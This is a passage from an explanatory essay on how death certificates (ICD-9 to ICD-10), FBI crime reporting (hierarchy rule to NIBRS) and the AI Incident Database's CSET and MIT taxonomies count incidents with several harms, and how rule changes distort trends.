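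For a patient with type 2 diabetes who dies in a diabetic coma, the cluster is 5A11/5A23, where 5A11 is the diabetes and 5A23 the coma. If a hospital admits the same patient to treat the coma, the order is 5A23/5A11. WHO specifies that the primary code comes first in case an analyst can keep only one. Mortality statistics then keep the cause of the condition, here the diabetes, and hospital statistics keep the main reason for admission, here the coma.

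ICD-11 also lets a coder mark one condition as the cause of another, as its manifestation, or merely as associated with it. Coders must include a known cause in almost all cases, while manifestations are optional.

WHO does not allow coders to put everything that happened to a patient into one cluster. In one example, a person falls on an uneven pavement, gets concussion and breaks an arm. Each injury has its own cluster, and the code for the fall appears in both. An analyst who counted fall codes without checking which patient they belonged to would count two falls instead of one. Clusters preserve the links between codes, but analysts still have to decide what to count.

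### What AI incident records can borrow

The sequence in Part I would suit many AI incidents. If a chatbot leaks a customer's details, a thief uses them to empty her account and she then becomes depressed, a coder could enter the depression on line (a), the theft on line (b) and the leak on line (c). An analyst could later count the first harm, the last or all three. Part II could list contributing factors outside this sequence, such as the bank's weak identity checks, which might have made the theft easier but did not result from the leak.

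Incident databases could also copy the division of labour in death certification. A certifier describes what happened in free text, and a coder then classifies it. When the categories change, coders can go back to the original description.

The prevention argument is harder to apply to AI incidents. The conditions on a death certificate all help to explain one outcome, the death, whereas the harms of a compound incident are separate outcomes. Preventing the leak would have prevented everything that followed, which is a good reason to record where an incident began. But AI incidents often begin with a fault or an attack rather than a harm, so the argument supports recording a single risk type better than a single harm type. Fractional counts are harder to apply for the same reason. Several diseases can share responsibility for one death, but a customer who loses both her privacy and her savings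 has suffered both losses in full.

Death statistics also depend on institutions that AI incident databases lack. In the routine system WHO describes, a qualified doctor examines the body, takes a history from relatives and can consult the medical records. Coders of AI incidents work mostly from news reports, and may have to infer the order of events from an article written for another purpose. With less information, they are unlikely to be more consistent than the trained certifiers in Australia were.

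Families need a death certificate for burial and inheritance, so they have a strong legal reason to obtain one. A victim of AI-assisted fraud does not need to report it to any database. This difference affects the totals as well as individual records. The French study covered every death reported in a year, so when weighting reduced cancer's share, the combined share of other causes had to rise by the same amount. Fractional counts in an AI incident database add up only to the number of recorded incidents.

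WHO has a separate method, called verbal autopsy, for places where many people die at home without seeing a doctor. An interviewer asks relatives or carers a standard set of questions about the person's symptoms, medical history and circumstances before death, and doctors or computer programs use the answers to assign a cause. WHO warns that each stage can influence the share of deaths assigned to each cause, so the method is no substitute for full certification. It is still a more realistic model for AI incidents than full certification, because it needs neither a doctor at the bedside nor a complete register. Investigators could ask victims and operators the same questions about every incident, including which harms occurred and in what order, instead of relying on whatever details a reporter included.

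## Two changes of coding rule measured on the same records

A trend in single-label counts is sound only if the share of each harm's incidents that the label captures is stable, and a new coding rule can change that share suddenly. Dual coding measures the effect by classifying the same records under the old and new rules and comparing the totals. Since the events are the same, any difference must come from the rules or from how people and software applied them. American statisticians have done this on a large scale with death certificates and police records.

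### Coding 1996 deaths twice

American coders used ICD-9 for deaths from 1979 to 1998 and ICD-10 from 1999. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories instead of about 5,000, moved some diseases between groups and revised some of the rules for selecting the underlying cause. The National Center for Health Statistics, the part of CDC that compiles death statistics, wanted to know how much this would disrupt trends. In *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) reclassified deaths from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, under ICD-10.

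For each cause $i$, they calculated a comparability ratio, the number of deaths assigned to the cause under the new rules divided by the number assigned under the old:

$$C_i = \frac{D_{i,\text{ICD-10}}}{D_{i,\text{ICD-9}}}$$

Septicemia (blood poisoning), for example, had 17,791 deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.19. A ratio of 1 means the total stayed the same.

Software did most of the recoding, with one program turning the doctor's wording into codes and another applying the selection rules. The programs rejected about 20% of the year's 2,314,690 records, often because they involved rare causes or terms the software did not recognise. Staff had coded only 13,703 of the rejects by hand when the report came out, so the sample of 1,852,671 deaths was not random. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias unlikely, because the ratio depends on how deaths move between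 the two editions and not on how common each cause is. They left out causes that the sample covered poorly. The final ratios, which CDC still publishes on its *Comparability ratio* page, are close to the preliminary ones. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease went from 1.55 to 1.58, and the ratio for influenza and pneumonia went from 0.6982 to 0.6974.

### Why pneumonia deaths fell by 30%

Influenza and pneumonia had the lowest ratio on CDC's list, which means coders were about 30% less likely to select them under ICD-10. Influenza alone hardly changed, so nearly all the drop was in pneumonia.

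The reason was that ICD-10 applied Rule 3 to pneumonia far more widely than ICD-9 did. The rule tells coders to replace a tentatively selected condition if another one on the death certificate obviously caused it. If a stroke patient dies of pneumonia and the doctor lists both conditions, the death could count as pneumonia under ICD-9 but counts as a stroke under ICD-10. Most of the former pneumonia deaths moved to heart disease, strokes, cancer, chronic lung disease, septicemia, malnutrition and liver disease. A few moved to accidents, because ICD-9 let coders trace pneumonia back to an injury only if the injury happened less than four weeks before death, and ICD-10 relaxed that limit.

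The doctors' certificates did not change, so the any-mention count for pneumonia was the same in both codings. The comparability ratio for pneumonia is therefore the ratio of its two captured shares:

$$C_k = \frac{P_k^{\text{new}}}{P_k^{\text{old}}} = \frac{s_k^{\text{new}}}{s_k^{\text{old}}}$$

This doesn't hold for every cause, because ICD-10 also changed what some categories contain. Under ICD-9, coders filed terms such as "Alzheimer's dementia" under presenile dementia, and ICD-10 moved them to Alzheimer's disease. About 95% of the extra Alzheimer's deaths came from presenile dementia. The ratio for Alzheimer's therefore mostly measures a change of definition, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone which kind of change produced it.

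Many deaths can also move between causes when the ratio is near 1. The ratio for cancer was 1.007, but many deaths moved from pneumonia to cancer, and others moved from cancer to HIV because ICD-10 accepted that HIV could cause any cancer. Heart disease also gained deaths from pneumonia, but it lost more when ICD-10 began to treat cardiac arrest as an ill-defined condition. Its net loss of 1.4% amounted to 8,841 deaths.

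### Correcting a trend with the ratio

The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998, the last year of ICD-9. The preliminary figure for 1999 was 63,686, an apparent fall of 30.7%. To make the years comparable, Anderson and colleagues converted the 1998 figure to ICD-10 terms:

$$91{,}871 \times 0.6982 \approx 64{,}144$$

The fall from 64,144 to 63,686 is only 0.7%, or 0.6% with the final ratio. The growth equation for captured shares gives the same answer. Measured deaths in 1999 were 0.693 times those in 1998, which is the real change (a factor of 0.993) multiplied by the change in captured share (a factor of 0.698).

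The same method works for death rates. The age-adjusted rate seemed to drop by 32.1%, from 34.6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 23.5. Multiplying the 1998 rate by the ratio gives 24.2, which reduces the drop to 2.9%. A health minister who looked only at the published rates might have credited a vaccination campaign with saving tens of thousands of lives.

The correction assumes that a ratio measured on 1996 deaths still applied two years later. This seems reasonable for pneumonia, but it was not for Alzheimer's disease. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. The rule change would therefore move a growing number of deaths from presenile dementia to Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues estimated that 1998 certificates would give a ratio of at least 1.69, and that 1999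 certificates could give 1.8 or 1.9. Using the 1996 ratio of 1.55 would have made part of the rule's effect look like a real increase in the disease.

They also advised caution in applying the national ratios to a single state, sex, race or age group, because the mix of conditions on certificates varies between groups even though the rules are the same.

Some of the measured differences were not due to the rules. The ratio for viral hepatitis was 0.83, mainly because ICD-10 treated hepatitis as a consequence of HIV, but partly because the software wrongly coded some deaths as late effects of hepatitis. The ratio for road accidents was 0.85 because ICD-10 required the certificate to make clear that a *motor* vehicle was involved. American officials then decided that an accident on a road was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.98. Dual coding caught both problems early, which is a good reason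 to do it before publishing figures under a new rule.

### The effect on rankings

The 1996 deaths also provide two rankings of the same year's causes of death. The top five causes kept their places, but the next five did not:

| Rank | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Influenza and pneumonia | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV | Alzheimer's disease |
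| 9 | Suicide | HIV |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

A cause of death can fall in rank even when a new rule doesn't reduce the number of deaths assigned to it. Chronic liver disease gained about 4% more deaths under ICD-10 but still dropped out of the top ten because Alzheimer's disease moved in. Suicide fell one place although its total hardly changed. An analyst checking whether a new rule has affected a category's rank must therefore also check the ratios of the categories ranked near it.

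### The FBI's hierarchy rule

The FBI has collected crime counts from American police since 1930. Under its Summary Reporting System, police followed the hierarchy rule, reporting only the most serious offence in an incident. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) gives the order as murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (most kinds of theft) and motor vehicle theft. If someone robbed and then killed a victim, police reported only the murder. The Congressional Research Service suggests in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025) that the rule probably arose from the limits of paper forms.

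The rule had exceptions. Police always counted arson and two human trafficking offences, whatever else had happened. When they recorded a justifiable homicide, they also reported the crime that was in progress. The rule did not limit how many victims were counted, so injuring two people with a weapon counted as two aggravated assaults.

Sources disagree about the bottom of the order. Ramona Rantala, a statistician at the Bureau of Justice Statistics, puts motor vehicle theft above larceny in *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics* (2000), and treats the reverse order as an error that some police agencies made. But the FBI lists larceny before motor vehicle theft. Not everybody applied the same order, even though a fixed order of precedence is the simplest kind of selection rule.

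The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), lets police record up to ten offences per incident, along with details of the victims, offenders and property. A program can therefore apply the hierarchy rule to NIBRS records and work out what the old system would have counted. The old summary counts can't be converted to NIBRS counts, because they don't include the offences the rule left out.

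### How many offences the rule left out

Rantala compared the two counts for 1,131 police agencies in nine states between 1991 and 1996. The FBI later made similar comparisons with national data for 2014 and 2019. The table shows the percentage change in the count of each offence when police report through NIBRS. The 2019 total is calculated from the FBI's counts.

| Offence | Rantala, 1991–96 | FBI, 2014 | FBI, 2019 |
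|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | under +1 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Robbery | under +1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Aggravated assault | under +1 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Burglary | −0.5 | +1.0 | −2.2 |
| Larceny | +3.4 | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| Motor vehicle theft | +4.5 | +2.7 | +4.5 |
| All seven, including murder | +2 | +2.1 | +2.4 |

Murder did not change, because it was at the top of the hierarchy. Burglary fell in two of the comparisons because NIBRS also changed the unit of counting. Under the "hotel rule", breaking into ten rooms of one hotel is counted as one burglary. NIBRS extended this rule to storage facilities, where the old system had counted each unit separately. Rantala looked only at combinations of offences in the 1996 records and found that dropping the hierarchy rule raised the number of burglaries counted by 0.5%, so the published burglary figures combine two changes with opposite effects.

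The 2019 figure for rape is hard to believe. Only murder outranked rape, so the FBI attributes all 1,384 missing rapes to incidents that also included a murder. With 6,590 murders that year, this would mean about one rape for every five murders, yet the 2014 comparison found no effect. A likelier explanation is that NIBRS has separate codes for rape, sodomy and sexual abuse with an object. The old system, after it widened its definition in 2013, would count these together as a single rape.

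These changes are small compared with the share of incidents that involved several offences, which was 10.6% in 2014 and 11.6% in 2019, when the average was 1.13 offences per incident. This is because NIBRS covers 71 types of offence in this count, while the hierarchy covered seven. If a burglar also smashes up the house, NIBRS records a burglary and an act of vandalism. The old system would also have counted the burglary, but for vandalism it collected only arrests. The table therefore measures only how the hierarchy rule affected counts of the seven main crimes.

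### Some of the missing thefts were not missing

Most of the offences that the rule removed were larcenies. In the 1996 records, which Rantala restricted to incidents with one victim and one offender, 381,233 incidents included a larceny. The rule removed the larceny from 9,601 of these incidents because they also included another of the seven crimes.

But in more than 8,200 incidents, that combination was burglary and larceny. The FBI defines burglary as breaking in with intent to commit a serious crime or theft, so police should not normally report the theft as well. Some state laws define burglary only as breaking and entering, and require a separate record of anything stolen. Three of the nine states had 17% of the larcenies but 80% of the burglary-larceny combinations. In those three states, larceny rates rose by an average of 19.1% under NIBRS, compared with 3.4% for all nine.

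If all 8,200 were coding mistakes, the hierarchy rule hid only about 0.4% of larceny incidents instead of 2.5%. In these cases the old rule stopped police from counting one crime twice. Multi-label coding removes that protection, so coders need clear instructions on when one category already includes another. This also applies to AI incident databases whose harm categories overlap.

Rantala's method could not detect mistakes that police made under the old system, because she used NIBRS records converted to the old format, not the agencies' original reports. Such mistakes may matter more than the hierarchy rule. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 study by Susan Parker that found the old system substantially undercounted gun violence, mainly because police underreported aggravated assaults with a firearm and only secondarily because of the rule.

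### Why some categories lose more than others

How much a category loses depends on two things: how often it occurs with another category, and how often the other one takes the label. If $a_k$ is the share of incidents with harm $k$ that also involve another harm, and $b_k$ is the share of those in which the other harm becomes the primary label, then

$$s_k = 1 - a_k b_k.$$

Rantala's 1996 records contain enough detail to calculate both parts for each crime:

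| Offence | Occurs with another of the seven | Of those, labelled as the other offence | Incidents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Rape | 5.7% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Robbery | 7.1% | 14% | 1.0% |
| Aggravated assault | 2.0% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Burglary | 8.9% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 5.2% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Larceny | 2.5% | 100% | 2.5% |

Murder occurs with another crime more often than car theft does, but its count doesn't fall because no other crime outranks it. Larceny is always the crime left out when it occurs with another, but most larcenies happen on their own, which limits the loss. A category loses a large part of its total only if it often occurs with other crimes and ranks below them, and none of the seven crimes meets both conditions.

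Pneumonia often follows another illness, and under ICD-10 that illness is usually recorded as the cause of death. Converting the 1998 figure to ICD-10 terms removes about 27,700 pneumonia deaths, which is only 1.2% of the country's roughly 2.3 million annual deaths but 30% of the category. In AI incidents, psychological harm probably resembles pneumonia more than car theft, since it often follows a fraud, a leak or an injury that would be recorded instead.

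Averages can also hide large differences between places. In about 90% of Rantala's annual comparisons, the total for the seven crimes changed by 5.5% or less, but in one jurisdiction with more than 25,000 people, larceny rose by 64.9%. Percentage changes can be large when counts are small. If a town has two robberies in a year and one accompanies a murder, its robbery count doubles from one to two under NIBRS. Rantala advises places with small counts to publish the actual numbers instead of percentages.

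### When agencies change over in different years

ICD-10 applied to all American deaths from the start of 1999, so analysts knew exactly when the break in the data occurred, but police agencies moved to NIBRS over several decades. The FBI received NIBRS data from 663 agencies in 1991 and 8,497 in 2019, about half of those that sent it any data. New software was expensive, and some police chiefs feared that the new system would make crime appear to rise.

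When agencies switch to a new coding rule gradually, the change in the count can look like a trend. Suppose the number of car thefts never changes, NIBRS raises the count by 4.5%, and a tenth of the country switches to it each year. The national count will rise by about 0.45% a year for ten years, with no sudden jump. Correcting this requires a record of which agencies had switched by each date. The FBI long avoided the problem in its main national tables by converting NIBRS data back to the old format.

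When the FBI tried to make NIBRS the only format in January 2021, missing data became a much bigger problem than the hierarchy rule. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NIBRS Estimation Project* page, agencies using NIBRS that year covered only 65.7% of the population. The FBI accepted both formats again for 2022 and 2023. By 2023, NIBRS agencies covered 83.1% of the population, and the two formats together covered 94.3%. Participation was very uneven across states, with only 11% of agencies in Pennsylvania and 18% in Florida submitting NIBRS data as of May 2024. Castellano (2026) reports in *Journalists and Researchers* that the system was collecting data from 15,000 agencies by October 2026.

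RTI International, a research institute, has estimated the missing figures for the official statistics since the 2021 data year. Its *NIBRS estimation and extract file creation methodology report* explains that some agencies have not switched to NIBRS and others do not report for all 12 months. The estimates fill these gaps in coverage, which a comparability ratio cannot do because it only converts an existing count from one rule to another.

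Rantala warned in 2000 against comparing one year's summary data with another year's NIBRS data, because the difference would include real changes in crime, changes in reporting and errors in applying the old rule. The Real-Time Crime Index, which tracks crime across many police agencies, addresses part of this problem by translating NIBRS offences into the old categories. By the index's estimate, the effect of dropping the hierarchy rule is roughly 2% of property crime, and most of it should appear in the 2021 figures, with little or no effect on current ones.

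## The AI Incident Database as coded by CSET and by MIT

Two outside teams have classified incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with different taxonomies. Their results can be compared to see how a change of rule affects the coding, though more loosely than with dual coding. Annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, read incidents one by one and recorded the harms in each. The AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a large language model to assign each incident one type of risk and then rate the severity of each kind of harm.

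### Why the database has several taxonomies

The AIID has no single official classification. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) argued that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, so the database would accept several taxonomies. The first came from CSET, whose annotators had coded every incident in the database by the time of that paper but could not keep up as the database grew. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counted more than 540 incidents by June 2023, of which 100 had labels from the first edition of CSET's taxonomy.

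The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now has three entries: the second edition of CSET's taxonomy, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy of causes, and the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Whoever contributes a taxonomy is responsible for it. Under the database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), editors prefer contributors who have already coded the relevant incidents and will code new ones. But Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies covered the full database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) adds that the taxonomy fields are optional and that most entries have only core details such as the title, date and parties involved.

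The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its language model has classified every incident in the AI Incident Database, but the database's own site hosts labels for only 988 of them, judging by the totals on its *MIT* page. The database had 962 incidents in March 2025 and 1,366 a year later, so the labels it hosts probably stop in spring 2025. A trend drawn from them would misleadingly show every type of risk falling sharply after that date.

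The AIID's editors also sort new incidents into themes for their regular roundups, with one theme per incident. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April, some cybersecurity incidents also involved AI agents. The editors state that they placed each of these by its "main posture", meaning whether it was an ordinary failure or a hostile use of the system. In the AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July, they warn against treating the themes as measures of how often harms occurred. One editor had deliberately searched for older incidents in Kosovo, which increased the number of cases from there.

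### How CSET records several harms

CSET's definition of an AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm that it experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase divide harms into tangible ones, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, and intangible ones, such as discrimination, which outsiders generally cannot observe directly. Each harm is one or the other, but an incident can involve several of both. For example, the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 caused two kinds of tangible harm, killing 346 people and destroying two aircraft.

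Annotators also record whether a tangible harm happened. Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light and drives through it. If it injures a pedestrian, the annotator records a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the annotator records a near miss, and if the road is empty, an issue that could plausibly cause harm in future. Analysts can therefore count harm events separately from near misses.

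CSET does not separate intangible harms that occurred from those that might have occurred, because news reports often lack the necessary detail. Its totals for intangible harm therefore include both, and comparing them with a count of tangible harm events would make intangible harm look more common than it is.

In the version of the framework that CSET applied to the AIID, annotators answer a separate question about each of three intangible harms:

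- Did the incident involve detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech?
- Did the system treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race?
- Did it violate human rights, civil rights, civil liberties or democratic norms?

A "yes" to one question doesn't rule out a "yes" to the others, so an incident that causes all three harms is recorded under all three. Some fields also accept several values. For example, if a system discriminates by both race and sex, the field for the basis of discrimination lists both.

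The scheme can record several harms for one incident, but only harms that its taxonomy includes. Hoffmann and Frase left out psychological harm and loss of privacy. They chose three other harms because these were relatively frequent, interested policymakers and were easier to assess. If a chatbot leaks a customer's details and a thief empties her account, CSET's annotators would record the financial loss but have no category for the loss of privacy or her distress.

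The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines detrimental content to include scam emails and deepfakes, but notes that such content is often harmless in itself and can lead to injury or loss. A count of incidents with detrimental content therefore partly measures how harm came about.

Two annotators code each incident independently. Colleagues then review the annotations and check a random selection before publication. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, a Scottish football club's ball-tracking AI camera repeatedly mistook a linesman's or referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might call this an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

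The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives any-mention counts from this coding. It has one set for all the coded incidents and another for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. These are the most common grounds for differential treatment:

| Basis for differential treatment | All coded incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 43 | 37 |
| Sex | 21 | 18 |
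| National origin, citizenship or immigration status | 12 | 10 |
| Disability | 11 | 10 |
| Religion | 11 | 11 |
| Sexual orientation or gender identity | 11 | 7 |

Religion moves from joint fourth to third, although its count is the same in both columns. Sexual orientation and gender identity lose more than a third of their incidents. The labels did not change, so the difference comes entirely from which incidents are included. The totals for the full lists, 137 and 114, count mentions rather than incidents.

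### What a partial sample does to trends

CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. *How is AI harming us?*, the home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, now gives a total of 1,600 incidents, so CSET coded less than a fifth of the database.

Coverage affects a trend in the same way as captured share does. Growth in the coded total equals the real growth multiplied by the change in coverage. If incidents with financial loss doubled from 50 to 100 while coverage fell from 60% to 20%, the coded total would fall from 30 to 20. CSET has coded no incidents from after June 2024, so its data cannot show whether any harm has grown since then.

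Using percentages instead of totals would not solve the problem, because the coded incidents were not a random sample. Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that these incidents did not represent the database even at the time. She drew 200 incidents at random to test a later classification of how AI systems cause harm.

A random sample of that size lets researchers estimate how common each harm is without coding every incident. If 30% of 200 incidents involved financial loss, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points, which is small enough to rank the main harms but too large to detect small changes from year to year. Paeth and colleagues describe CSET's framework as an illustration of what annotation can achieve. The sample serves that purpose well, because it shows that human coders can record several harms per incident and how much labour this takes.

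### One risk label beside a severity profile

The tracker was built mainly to save labour. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, which sent two requests per incident to Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In response to the first, the model summarised the news reports, listed the harms and chose the risk categories. It then rated the severity of each harm in response to the second. The second request contained only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. As a result, the model could not rate any harm it had left off the list.

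The risk categories are the domains and subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each incident gets one domain and one subdomain. Mylius added the severity ratings because the domains mainly describe risks and have no categories for physical injury, financial loss or property damage.

The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and an older version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes measurable criteria for the levels. An incident $i$ therefore has one subdomain $d_i$ and a profile of ratings $v_{i1}, v_{i2}, \dots, v_{iK}$, one for each of $K$ harm categories. The subdomains give single-label counts, while the profile gives an any-mention count for each harm at any chosen severity $t$:

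$$A_k(t) = \#\{\,i : v_{ik} \ge t\,\}$$

For example, *From Incidents to Insights* mentions a case in which scammers allegedly used AI-generated images to impersonate the actor Brad Pitt. A Frenchwoman reportedly divorced her husband and sent them $850,000. The case fits naturally in subdomain 4.3, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". Her financial loss can have a high rating in the severity profile without displacing any other harm.

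A reader could learn little about her losses from the subdomain alone, because the definition of 4.3 includes plagiarism and humiliating or sexual imagery as well as financial scams. Subdomain 1.2, exposure to toxic content, includes child sexual abuse material, so an AI-generated sexual image of a child could fit either subdomain. The published definitions do not rank the subdomains, so the model has to choose the best fit.

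These labels have produced some of the tracker's best-known trends. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's figures, the share of incidents in subdomain 4.3 rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. The share of capability failures can fall even when their number rises. For example, if they rise from 40 to 50 while all incidents double from 100 to 200, their share drops from 40% to 25%.

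Of the 988 labeled incidents on the AIID's site, 283 are in the malicious actors domain, including 193 in subdomain 4.3. A later summary on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page lists 426 incidents in the domain, including 329 in the subdomain. The subdomain therefore grew by 136 incidents, while the rest of the domain grew by only seven, from 90 to 97. If the tracker's rules stayed the same between the two dates, nearly all the growth in malicious use was in this one mixed category. An analyst would need the severity profiles to find out whether financial scams or sexual images accounted for the growth.

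### Did compound incidents almost double?

The severity profiles allow a direct count of incidents that cause moderate or severe harm in several categories. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* page, their number has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

Much of this growth reflects the database itself growing. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If all incidents grew by a factor of 1.5 and serious compound incidents by almost 2, the compound share grew by a factor of just under 1.33. It might have gone from 15% to almost 20%, for example. This is a much smaller change than a doubling, but it would still lower the captured share of harms that tend not to get the primary label.

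The rise could also come partly from how people collect reports. *From Incidents to Insights* found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in its download of the AIID. It reports that one frequent contributor stopped looking for more articles when further ones added nothing new or when time ran out. A language model, like a human coder, will tend to find more harms when it has more articles to read.

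Overlapping categories are another possible reason. A deepfake that mocks a politician's ethnicity could count as toxic content, differential treatment and a violation of civil rights, even though all three ratings describe much the same damage. If deepfakes become more common, so will incidents with harm in several categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that malicious actors accounted for a growing share of incidents with several kinds of harm over five years. But their share of all incidents also grew, so this does not show that malicious incidents became more likely to cause several kinds of harm.

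### From ten harm categories to thirteen

The tracker originally had ten harm categories, adapted from CSET's framework. The current version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has thirteen. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The table compares the three schemes:

| Kind of harm | CSET's taxonomy for the AIID | Tracker with ten categories | Tracker with thirteen categories |
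|---|---|---|---|
| Physical injury or death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to property, infrastructure or the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic or detrimental content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violation of rights or democratic norms | One question | Two categories | Two categories |
| Loss of privacy | No | Yes | Yes |
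| Psychological harm | No | No | Yes |
| Epistemic harm | No | No | Yes |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Within detrimental content | No separate category | Yes |

Psychological harm to the woman deceived by the fake Brad Pitt could be rated only on the newest scale. A leak of personal data that caused distress but no other damage would count as no harm under CSET's categories, one harm on the ten-category scale and two on the thirteen-category scale.

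Adding categories can therefore create a false increase in compound incidents. Suppose the database gains 100 incidents every year, with the same mix of harms. Twenty cause moderate harm in at least two of the ten original categories, and another ten cause moderate harm in one original category as well as psychological harm, a new category. If the tracker used the new scale only for new incidents, the number of compound incidents would jump from 20 to 30 in the year of the change. An incident's highest rating in any category could also rise, but not fall. Toxic content could appear to decline if the model began to rate child abuse material only under its own category.

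Recoding the old incidents prevents this break, and the tracker's team appears to have done so. The MIT AI Risk Initiative states in its description of the incident timeline that its model has classified all incidents in the database on the thirteen-category scale. It still describes the page for viewing individual incidents as having ten categories, so the documentation is not fully up to date. The team also does not say whether it measured the near-doubling of serious compound incidents on the old scale or the new one.

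Mylius said that one reason to use a language model is that it can recode old data. This is an advantage over CSET's method, since human annotators would have to read everything again. But a model can only find harms that appear in the reports. If journalists in 2017 seldom asked victims about their mental health, psychological harm will seem rarer in that year no matter how often the model rereads the articles.

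Changing the model that classifies incidents can also cause a break in the series. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. Publishing the old and new totals for each category would let analysts calculate comparability ratios, as they can for causes of death.

### How accurate the ratings are

In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. A few were much further off. Errors were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those with numerical criteria. If the estimate means that a fifth of incidents had at least one wrong rating out of ten, and errors were independent, only about 2% of individual ratings were wrong. But a one-point error can move an incident into or out of the group with moderate harm in several categories.

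The tracker's website now claims that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The evidence published so far comes from a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, including at least one from each domain, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The team compared the classifications of eight language models with these labels.

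For severity, the team used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two coders beyond what chance would give. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. If $O_{ab}$ is the number of ratings for which one reviewer chose level $a$ and the other chose level $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the number expected by chance, then

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}.$$

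Squaring the differences penalises large disagreements heavily. Choosing 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as choosing 2 and 3.

The two experts' kappa for severity was only 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale, so a model can match human agreement and still be unreliable. The experts may still have agreed on most ratings, because kappa can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same. For example, if two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 possible harms as negligible and 10 as moderate, and they agree on 84 negligible harms and 4 moderate ones, they agree 88% of the time but have a kappa of 0.33. Yet they agree on only 4 of the 16 harms that at least one of them rated moderate, and those ratings determine whether an incident is compound.

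The comparison also favours the models slightly. The human score measures how well one expert agreed with another, while each model's score measures how well it agreed with the consensus. Discussion should remove some of the individual reviewers' mistakes, so the consensus is easier to match than a single reviewer's first attempt.

The pilot had other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It used only ten incidents, so reclassifying one changes the rate of exact agreement on domains by ten percentage points. The team refined its instructions for another taxonomy, the risk levels of the EU AI Act, on the same incidents it used for testing. The study covered only ten kinds of harm, so it provides no evidence on the three new categories. Two of those, psychological and epistemic harm, are intangible, and CSET's annotators found intangible harms the hardest to agree on.

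A model's answers can also vary between runs. When the team ran each model three times on the same incident, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Random inconsistency has little effect on a total of hundreds of incidents, but it can affect small categories.

In the pilot, each model had to choose a single domain and subdomain. The team suggests that a model could instead score how relevant every category is to an incident. These scores would show when two risks fit an incident almost equally well. An analyst could also divide each score by the sum of the incident's scores to get weights for a fractional count. However, a relevance score of 40% for privacy would not mean that privacy accounted for 40% of the harm.

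### Why severity scores cannot be added

Mylius warns that a given level does not represent the same amount of harm in every category. A 3 for financial loss is worse than a 2 for financial loss, but it isn't necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Adding up an incident's ratings therefore doesn't give a reliable measure of how bad it was overall.

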